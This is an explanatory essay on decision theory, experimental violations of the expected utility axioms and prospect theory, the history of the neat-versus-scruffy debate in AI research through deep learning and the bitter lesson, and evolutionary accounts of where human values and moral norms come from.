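If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

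EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The proof shows how to assign utilities. Suppose a person's best prize is a beach holiday, the worst is an umbrella, and a weekend in a city is in between. We give the holiday a utility of 1 and the umbrella 0. Continuity implies that the person likes some gamble between the holiday and the umbrella exactly as much as getting the weekend for sure. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of the holiday, the weekend's utility is 0.6.

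Consider a coin toss between the weekend and the holiday. Independence lets us replace the weekend with the 60% chance of the holiday, so the coin toss amounts to a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80% chance of the holiday. We can reduce any lottery over these prizes to a chance of the best prize in this way. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

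The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice of numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale. With ten prizes, the other eight numbers determine a person's preferences among infinitely many lotteries, so the theory is both short and powerful. But it does not predict those numbers, and someone who wants an umbrella more than anything else can satisfy every axiom.

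In this theory, we assign the holiday more utility because the person prefers it, not the other way round. Someone could satisfy the axioms by habit, or by consulting an enormous list of memorised choices, without anything in their head that corresponds to u. Whether brains do compute something like u is a question for neuroscience.

### Paying to go round in circles

The usual argument for transitivity is that someone who violates it can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay at least $1 for each improvement. It starts with C and pays a trader $1 to swap it for B. It then pays $1 to swap B for A, and another $1 to swap A for C. The agent has C again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

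Philosophers call this a money pump. It is the best-known coherence argument, an argument that an agent whose preferences break conditions such as transitivity can end up worse off by its own standards. It assumes that the agent accepts every trade it likes without looking ahead, and that somebody knows its preferences and wants to exploit them. An agent that saw where the trades were leading could refuse the first one. But cyclic preferences can do harm even when nobody exploits them. If an employer's preferences among three applicants form a cycle, the applicant interviewed last may get the job just for being last.

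### A certain million

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom with a pair of choices. With the amounts in dollars, people first choose between

- $1 million for certain, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

They then choose between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million but also prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Writing the amounts in millions, taking the certain million requires

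u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

But preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

which is the exact opposite. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the person likes money or dislikes risk.

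The American statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the axioms, made the common choices himself when he first saw the problem. He changed his mind after rewriting it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble instead | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
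| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage concluded that his first answer had been a mistake.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simpler version in 1979. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing both probabilities by the same number shouldn't change which option has the higher expected utility. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect.

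Researchers still argue about how common violations of independence are, because people given the same choice twice often answer differently. Suppose someone's preferences follow expected utility theory, but they make random errors of a fixed size. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors change more answers. In one standard model of such errors, a person who picks the certain prize 88% of the time will pick the corresponding scaled-down option only 62% of the time. This person will produce the Allais pattern, choosing the certain prize but then the riskier scaled-down option, in about a third of pairs and the opposite pattern in only 7%, even though their preferences satisfy independence.

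Christina McGranaghan and colleagues avoided this bias in 2024 by asking people how much each gamble was worth to them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are biased too. They propose counting the effect only when most choices favour the certain prize and most favour the longer shot after the probabilities are scaled down, since ordinary errors should not reverse a majority. An earlier survey found evidence of the effect in 78% of 143 experiments, but under the stricter test it appears in 41%, and the opposite effect in 7%. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, each appears in only 10% of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the difference to the gambles, because earlier experimenters mostly used payoffs and probabilities for which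 the effect is strong. The violation is therefore real but less general than the textbook examples suggest.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Transitivity seems harder to give up than independence, and earlier experimenters had looked for violations without finding any clear ones. Tversky designed gambles to produce them in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each of the next four cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as coloured sectors of a disc, without numbers. He expected people to overlook the small difference between neighbouring discs and take the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first disc and the last.

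Eighteen Harvard students tried the gambles, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weeks, these eight chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. With the gambles labelled a to e, one student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight students violated transitivity in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted.

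Car buyers may do the same. In Tversky's example, a customer who plans to spend $2,089 on a basic car agrees to add power steering, a radio and other extras, each seeming cheap next to the price of the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the customer then realises that the extras together aren't worth $504.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the options a person chooses most often from each pair can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclic preferences. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. But on each day she ranks the places by distance, so her preferences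 that day can't form a cycle.

Changing rankings can't explain every set of choices, though. If someone prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, so they must prefer x to z at least 80% of the time. In general, if P(x,y) is how often a person chooses x over y,

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

The student above chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. The student did so only 15% of the time. Over 20 trials, that is three choices instead of six, which could be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of these inequalities together, only one of the eight students broke them by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment using three sets of gambles and 18 students they had not selected in advance. Only one student's choices broke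 the inequalities significantly, for two of the three sets. The test was fairly sensitive, as it rejected about 77% of simulated choice patterns that did break the inequalities.

Even if this defence of transitivity is right, someone who prefers x to y on Monday and y to x on Friday can still pay to swap them back and forth every week. The professor has a good reason to change her ranking, since she is in a different place, but Tversky's gambles stayed the same. So even if people are transitive at every moment, one fixed utility function may not describe them.

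The inequalities can also miss real cycles. Someone who half the time prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and the other half has the reverse preferences, will choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and so satisfy the inequalities. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticised the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, tested transitivity using the time people take to choose. People are slower and less consistent when two options seem almost equally good, so cycles caused by random errors should usually include at least one slow choice. In one dataset, majority choices violated transitivity in about 21% of the possible cycles, and in just over half of these violations every choice was fast. In another, the figures were 15% and 90%. Using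 a stricter method that also considers how often people chose each option, they conclude that a substantial part of the violations cannot be explained by any combination of transitive preferences and random errors. In the most frequent cycles, people accepted each of a series of small trade-offs but reversed their choice when they saw the total, as in Tversky's account. Transitivity therefore fails for some people in some situations, although less often than Tversky's results from selected students suggest.

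### Prices that contradict choices

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's choices between bets can be inconsistent with the prices they put on them. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payout. In one later example, the safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the original experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same inconsistency among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were flawed, but in 1979 they got the same result with real payments and tighter controls.

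In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed only about 10% of these reversals to cyclic preferences, although the prices and choices together appear to form a cycle. Someone who prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6 appears to value the long shot the same as $6, prefer $6 to $4, value $4 the same as the safe bet, and prefer the safe bet to the long shot. Most reversals came from people pricing the long shot higher than the amount of cash they would choose over it. One explanation is that people asked for a price in dollars start from the $16 prize and don't reduce it enough.

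Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often have no preference stored in advance and construct one when asked, by a method that depends on the question. If so, people in these cases lack the single set of preferences that the theorem needs to derive a utility function. This conclusion is more plausible for unfamiliar things, such as odd bets or the cash value of a wetland, than for familiar ones such as tea and coffee. Constructed preferences can still be predictable. Reversals mostly go in the same direction, which suggests that the construction follows rules.

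The wording of a choice can also affect it. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, some people imagine being $300 richer and choose between gaining another $100 and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. Others imagine being $500 richer and choose between losing $100 and a coin toss between losing $200 and losing nothing. Both groups are choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. In the replication *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84% of people avoided the gamble when it was described as gains, but only 56% did when it was described as losses. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found effects of this kind even with full descriptions, although critics of such experiments often suspect that the descriptions leave something out.

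### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published a mathematical theory of these departures in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In prospect theory, people evaluate gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also give outcomes weights that differ from the probabilities. For a gamble with a single prize x and probability p, the value is

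V = w(p)v(x)

In the 1992 version, v(x) is x^0.88 for a gain, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. A loss of $100 therefore hurts as much as a gain of about $250 pleases. For gains, the weight is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

This formula exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. A 1% chance has a weight of about 0.06, and a 99% chance about 0.91.

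The theory reproduces the choices over Israeli pounds. If 3,000 pounds has a value of 1, 4,000 has a value of 1.29. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so the gamble is worth about 0.8, less than the certain 3,000. When both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, their weights are 0.29 and 0.26. The 3,000 is then worth 0.29 and the 4,000 is worth 0.34, so the preference reverses. This happens because going from certainty to a 25% chance reduces the weight by a larger proportion than going from 80% to 20%.

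Prospect theory is a fairly clean theory of behavior that violates the axioms. Its equations are longer than those of expected utility, but they need only a few constants. Its least tidy part is the reference point, because the equations don't determine what people treat as a gain or a loss. The constants that fit best also vary from problem to problem. With the constants given above, the theory wrongly predicts that people will turn down the certain $1 million in Allais's problem, because it makes $5 million too attractive.

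The main findings have held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The pooled answers matched the original result on 94% of the questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions also replicated, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The least reliable finding was that people who avoid risks when choosing between gains seek them when choosing between losses.

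Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the paired answers and expected utility for 44%. Part of this gap arises because prospect theory permits more answers. Two questions with two options each have four possible pairs of answers. In a typical comparison, prospect theory is consistent with three of those pairs and expected utility with two, so random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time and expected utility 50%. Prospect theory still does clearly better than chance, and expected utility does slightly worse. But Kahneman and Tversky had picked these questions because expected utility fails on them.

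Expected utility theory and prospect theory are much closer in accuracy on a broader range of questions. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They used neural networks to find the best possible utility and weighting functions, then tested them on pairs the networks had not seen. Expected utility correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4% of pairs, and prospect theory in 82.3%. A network that could use any information about both gambles reached 84.8%. Relaxing every axiom therefore improved these predictions by only about three percentage points, although the gain was larger for predicting how many people would choose each gamble.

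The network did better mainly because the value people put on a gamble depends on the other options available, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. Peterson and colleagues recovered nearly all of its advantage with a model that blends two utility functions and two weighting functions, using small networks to set how much each contributes. That model is more complicated than prospect theory, and it still describes averages across people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested individuals on choices with both known and unknown probabilities, and found that expected utility fits some people considerably better than others.

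### Mistakes or values

The axioms may be the right standard, which people sometimes fail to meet, as they do in arithmetic. Or the axioms may leave out things people reasonably care about. Each explanation fits some of the violations in these experiments better than others.

People mostly accept transitivity as a principle. Most of Tversky's students said that preferences should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that theirs were not. One saw his record and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that had produced his answers, which was to compare options one feature at a time, the same student called it reasonable. Tversky partly agreed. The rule saves effort and usually works, and it causes trouble mainly when somebody has arranged the options to exploit it. On this view, it can be sensible to use a method that sometimes violates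 the axiom.

Choices that change with the wording of the options are the hardest to defend as reflecting a person's values. Few people would insist that $400 is worth more to them when they think of it as $300 plus $100 than as $500 minus $100.

People disagree more about independence. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had violated it still did so afterwards. They may have a good reason. Someone who turns down a guaranteed $1 million and then draws ticket 1 will feel much worse than someone who never had more than an 11% chance of winning. If getting nothing after refusing a guaranteed million is a different outcome from just getting nothing, with its own utility, the two inequalities no longer conflict. With utilities of 0 for just getting nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million, the common choices are consistent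 as long as getting nothing after refusing the million has a utility below −0.5.

However, this defence can be used to excuse any pattern of choices. If we may describe each outcome by what the person gave up to get it, even the agent in the money pump can be consistent, because "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes. The axioms rule something out only if we first decide which differences between outcomes a person may reasonably care about, and the axioms don't specify which.

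This makes it harder to infer people's values from their choices. A person who treats an 80% chance as if it were 61% might be misjudging the odds, or might understand them and care about certainty for its own sake. The choices would be the same in either case, so we need other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as whether the person changes their mind after someone explains the odds. Even that evidence is ambiguous if preferences are partly constructed, because the explanation may create a preference the person didn't already have.

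## Neats and scruffies in AI research, 1970s to 2010s

Even if people often violate the axioms of rational choice, an engineer could build a machine that obeys them. AI researchers disagreed for decades about whether intelligent machines should be based on formal principles of this kind. The "neats" looked for a small set of principles, ideally with proofs. The "scruffies" expected intelligence to need many different methods and a lot of specific knowledge about the world.

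The psychologist Robert Abelson brought the labels into print in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (1981), where he credited them to an "easily guessable colleague". Contributors to an online discussion, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), identified the colleague as Roger Schank, who worked with Abelson at Yale on programs that understood stories.

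Abelson sided with the scruffies, partly because elegant theories in other fields had explained less than people had hoped. In the 1950s, anthropologists found that they could define a society's words for relatives by combining a few features, such as sex and generation. "Mother" and "father" differ only in sex, for example. They hoped to analyse the rest of language and culture in the same way, but almost nothing else except pronouns turned out to be so orderly. Abelson compared the formal analysis of language to studying baseball through the physics of bat and ball. The physics correctly predicts where the ball can go, but nobody could work out from it what an inning is.

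### A proof and a restaurant

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was the leading neat. In 1958 he proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and decide what to do by deduction. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the program deduces that the first step is to walk to the car. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked in *Discussion of the Paper*. He pointed out that a taxi might be cheaper, and that a machine with millions of facts in memory would need a way to pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in this simple example, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. He hoped eventually to turn the theory of knowledge into a branch of applied mathematics.

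Cordell Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described a working program of this type, called QA3. In one example, a robot has to get an object from point b to point d. QA3 starts with three axioms:

AT(object, b, s₁)

AT(object, b, s) → AT(object, c, push(object, b, c, s))

AT(object, c, s) → AT(object, d, push(object, c, d, s))

The first axiom places the object at b in the starting situation, s₁. According to the second, whenever the object is at b in a situation s, pushing it from b to c produces a situation in which it is at c. The third is the same rule for pushing it from c to d.

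QA3 then tries to prove that there is a situation in which the object is at d. It assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. If the object is never at d, it can never be at c, because a push would take it from there to d. So it can never be at b either, but the first axiom places it there. QA3 keeps track of the situations it uses in the proof, and these give the robot its plan:

push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁))

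The answer, read from the inside out, is that the robot pushes the object from b to c and then from c to d. The same procedure solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and wrote simple computer programs. Its answers are guaranteed to be correct if the axioms are true.

It is hard to write enough true axioms. These three axioms don't imply, for example, that a second object stays where it is while the robot pushes the first. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The most direct solution is to write an axiom for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 50 actions and 1,000 facts could require nearly 50,000 such axioms.

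Schank's group at Yale took a different approach with a program called SAM, which Lehnert described in *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975). SAM used scripts, which are descriptions of the usual course of events in a familiar setting. In one story, John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating, but when someone asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", because in the restaurant script customers eat what they order.

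When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM replied that the hostess did. In the script, the customer always gets a menu, but the person who brings it can vary, so SAM took the question to be about who brought it. Lehnert compared this with a logical proof. A program could deduce the answer "no" from the premises that a customer gets one menu, that one person brings it, and that the waiter and the hostess are different people. But nothing in the proof would lead it to add who did bring the menu, which is presumably what the questioner wants to know.

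SAM answered "why" questions from a list of goals in the script. For example, it answered that John got a menu so that he could order, and paid so that he could leave. But it couldn't use the script to explain why he walked to the restaurant instead of driving. Lehnert also noted that smoke coming from a wall is strange while smoke from a barbecue pit is not, and that recognising the difference would require knowledge from outside the script. In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could write a script for every possible story, and proposed more general planning mechanisms for stories without one.

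Critics doubted that such programs had any general theory behind them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that Schank's scheme might be just "a collection of heuristics" that suited certain kinds of examples (quoted in Wardrip-Fruin 2008, *EP 4.4*). Abelson admitted that SAM would accept a prankster's script in which the customer eats the bill and hands the food to the cashier. He thought scripts obeyed strict constraints, such as the rule that each event must make the next one possible, but that the programmers had left many of these constraints unstated.

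QA3 and SAM shared one weakness. People had to write down everything the program would need to know, whether as axioms or as scripts.

### Minsky's case for many representations

Marvin Minsky of MIT defended a mixture of methods in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), which *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991. Patrick Winston, who introduced the essay, wrote that scientific and engineering education leads people to expect a compact explanation of everything, including intelligence, so newcomers to AI ask for its basic laws. Winston said that AI had nothing comparable to Kirchhoff's laws, two short rules about current and voltage that let electrical engineers work out how a circuit behaves once they know its components.

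Minsky thought AI researchers were wrongly imitating physics and should learn from biology. In his view, the brain's abilities come from thousands of specialised systems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He criticised both researchers who relied only on logic and those who hoped a neural network with almost no built-in structure could learn everything.

He mainly argued that different problems need different representations. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes, guess at Mary's motives and expect Jack to have the book afterwards. If one way of thinking about the sentence fails, another may still work.

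Minsky also showed how a poor representation can hide something simple. One standard form in logic lists every combination that would make a claim true, so "at least two of A, B, C and D are true" becomes AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD. For "at least ten of these twenty statements are true", the list has 184,756 combinations, but a system that can count needs only a short sentence. This is a good reason to use several representations, but it doesn't rule out a short theory of how to choose or learn them.

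In 1995 Minsky called the brain a kludge, meaning a patched-together solution, and cited the hundreds of parts listed in the index of any large neuroscience textbook. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson replied in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that even if the brain is a kludge, computer intelligences don't have to be. Evolution can only modify existing animals, and every intermediate form has to survive, whereas an engineer can start over. Nilsson still thought the field needed both camps, because scruffies were better at exploring beyond established theory and neats were better at turning the discoveries into something people could teach.

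The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman gave a reason, independent of evolution, to expect intelligent machines to be messy. Writing in the discussion by Engelson and colleagues, he argued that an intelligent system has to store its conclusions because it must act too quickly to work everything out again. Some of its information will be wrong, and by the time it discovers a mistake, conclusions based on that mistake will be scattered through its memory and can take too long to find. Even 50 yes-or-no facts have about 10^15 possible combinations, so a system cannot check for contradictions by trying them all. Sloman called this a neat theory of why working intelligent systems have to be scruffy. The argument applies to systems with limited time and memory, so a theory of ideal agents could be clean even if Sloman is right.

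### The victory of the neats

By the mid-1990s, many researchers had moved from logic and hand-written rules to probability. In their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported that some people saw this as "a victory of the neats". One of their main examples was speech recognition, where hidden Markov models had replaced various improvised methods.

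A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of units, such as parts of words, that a program cannot observe directly. Each unit produces a sound that the program can measure. If sₜ is the unit at moment t and xₜ the measured sound, the probability of a whole series of units and sounds is

P(s, x) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) P(xₜ | sₜ)

The symbol ∏ means that we multiply the terms for every moment together. The first term is the probability that one unit follows another, and the second is the probability that a unit produces a given sound. During training, an algorithm optimises these probabilities to make a large set of recordings as likely as possible. To recognise new speech, the program searches for the series of units that best explains the sounds.

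Minsky had complained that logic cannot handle near misses and suggestive clues, and probability gave the neats a rigorous way to use them. Suppose someone saying "beach" is 1.5 times as likely to produce a certain blurred sound as someone saying "peach", but "peach" follows "ripe" 30 times as often as "beach" does. If the sound comes after "ripe", the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "peach".

The model is a poor theory of speech, though. It assumes that each unit depends only on the one before, but a verb may have to agree with a subject ten words earlier. Researchers had a clean theory of how to learn from recordings and combine evidence, but the facts about English were in a large table of estimated probabilities that nobody had derived from a principle. So the neats won by no longer trying to state the content of intelligence in axioms.

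### A short rule with a complicated product

Neural networks widened this division. In *Controversies and Alternative Paradigms*, Nilsson (2010) recounts how a group in San Diego helped revive them in the 1980s, and how David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a training method called back-propagation. The method works backwards through the network from the error in the output to find the direction in which the error rises most steeply. The training equation in the first section requires this direction.

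The smallest useful example has two weights in a row and outputs y = w₂w₁x. If the input x is 1, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. Suppose it should be 5, and measure the error as half the square of the difference. A small increase in w₁ raises the output by three times as much, because w₂ multiplies the change, and a small increase in w₂ raises it by twice as much. The output is too high by 1, so the error rises at a rate of 3 with w₁ and 2 with w₂. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to 5.87.

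In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used this method to train a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs. In a competition to identify objects in new photographs, the network's top five guesses omitted the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best team. The researchers had designed the layers and the training procedure, but nobody had chosen the individual weights or decided which patterns the network should detect. Sloman had remarked in 1996 that neural networks combined neat mathematics with behaviour that was scruffy and hard to understand. By 2020, Russell and Norvig suggested in their textbook that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, might be "a resurgence of the scruffies".

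This success counts against some of what Minsky expected. He doubted that people could build "one single, huge net" that learned everything by itself, since evolution had needed billions of years to produce the brain. He also thought neural networks would not in general be able to parse the nested phrases of natural language, which large language models now handle well. In Minsky's defence, these models do have some built-in structure, including a mechanism for relating each word to earlier ones, and he allowed that networks might fail only at sizes larger than anyone needed. But he had expected designers to need to assemble thousands of specialised parts, and the designers of these models did not.

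Some researchers were uneasy about relying on systems they couldn't explain. In a 2017 lecture, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared machine learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering often comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Such cases show that a good theory can come later, but not what it would explain. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone understood inheritance, and genetics later explained how breeding works much better than it explained any particular plant. Theories of training, which a later section covers, could likewise explain how training works much better than they explain any particular trained model.

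### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew a more general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. General methods that could use much more computation eventually did better. He named two such methods, search and learning.

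His explanation is that researchers plan as though the available computation were fixed. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A team writing rules by hand cannot speed up nearly that fast.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also used a good deal of human knowledge, because its designers had built in about 8,000 features for judging positions. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, fits the lesson better. It started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional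 programs. Vision is a mixed case because the successful networks still had some built-in assumptions about images, as Sutton acknowledges.

Sutton agrees with the neats about methods and with the scruffies about what the methods produce. He wants researchers to build in only general ways of learning, but he thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect an endlessly complex world.

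The history supports his claim about methods better than his claim about minds. Researchers failed to write down the contents of a mind in advance, but someone might still be able to summarise those contents once a network has learned them. Biologists could not guess the genetic code either, but when they worked it out, it fitted in a table of 64 entries. Finding out whether trained networks contain anything so orderly requires examining them.

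AlphaZero also shows why a short description of how a system was made may not be enough to understand it. The rules of chess, the learning program and its random seed together determine the trained network, and they take up far less space than the network's weights. But to predict a move from them, someone would have to repeat the training, which took 44 million games. For a language model, the description would also have to include the huge collection of text it learned from.

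Engineers can therefore build very capable systems without a theory of what those systems will contain. To predict how such a system will behave in an unfamiliar situation, they would need either a theory of learning that lets them do this without repeating the training, or a way to work out the behavior from the trained network.

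## How evolution and the brain produce values: findings from the 1990s to 2026

Expected utility theory takes a person's wants as given, so a theory of human values would also have to explain where those wants come from. Part of the answer is natural selection, in which genes spread when their carriers leave more surviving offspring. That rule is simple, but the creatures it produces need not have an equally simple goal.

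### Many drives instead of one goal

In 1988, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that the varied social behaviour within a species could come from a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied to different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, replied that this kind of reasoning confuses evolution with the organisms it produces. At conception, an animal inherits genes that spread because of how they affected its ancestors. Those genes were selected under past conditions, so the animal behaves adaptively today only where the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to its inherited mechanisms.

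Sweetness is a simple example. Ancestors who liked sweet food presumably ate more ripe fruit and raised more children, so people now like sweet food. Those ancestors didn't need to know about calories or think about children. Sweetness is a proxy, something people pursue for its own sake although selection favoured the taste for it because of its effect on reproduction.

The two views make different predictions when conditions change. *Adaptation executors*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, an online community that discusses rationality and AI, uses the example of people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins. If taste aimed at reproductive success, these people would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but they don't. Many people also want sex but use contraception to avoid having children, which would be odd if reproduction were the underlying goal.

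Biologists can still predict a lot by treating animals as if they were maximising something. The marginal value theorem, for example, states that an animal gathering food should leave a patch once its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole area, including travel time. If a bird can average ten berries a minute overall, it should leave a bush when the bush yields fewer than ten. Foraging animals roughly follow this rule. Tooby and Cosmides don't object to such findings, but they think the match between behaviour and the rule needs explaining. Some mechanism inside the bird produces the match, and someone who knows only the rule can't tell when the bird will stop following it.

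They also point out a gap in population genetics. Its equations track variation, so a gene drops out of the analysis once everyone carries the same version. But genes that everyone shares build most of an organism's complex machinery, including whatever produces its wants. The theory of selection is clean, but it has no comparable mathematics for the designs that selection produces.

This is a strong argument against a single built-in goal of reproducing. It is weaker support for the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short description, because it doesn't establish how many drives there are or how they combine. If there were twenty drives with fixed weights, for example, they could be described on one page. The drives also interact with what each person learns. Shard theory, covered in a later section, is an attempt to describe how that might happen.

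### Morality as cooperation

Moral values might be tidier than other values. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) proposes that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, some evolved and some invented. The paper takes these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. From them it derives seven kinds of behaviour that it predicts people everywhere will consider good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

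Property shows how the derivation works. Suppose two animals want a carcass worth 10 to each, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −30. If they always fight, and each wins half the time, each averages −10. Now suppose that whoever arrives first fights to keep the carcass and the other gives way. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 5. An animal that fought every time in a population with this convention would gain 10 when it arrived first and average −10 when it didn't, for an overall average of 0. The convention therefore persists without anyone enforcing it.

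To test the theory, Curry and colleagues searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions. They examined 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases of people judging one of the seven behaviours morally good or bad. In 961 of them, people judged it good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

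The result is less overwhelming than 961 to 1 suggests. The instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and English has few neutral words for such things. The reports were also patchy. They contained evidence of respect for property in 54 societies but of fairness in only nine, and the average society had evidence for between four and five of the seven behaviours. Two of the three coders helped write the study. The third, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed with them about fairness only slightly more often than chance before they discussed their differences. The survey does show fairly well that none of the 60 societies generally condemns any of the seven. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to search reports on 256 societies for words associated with each behaviour, and again found most of the seven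 in most societies.

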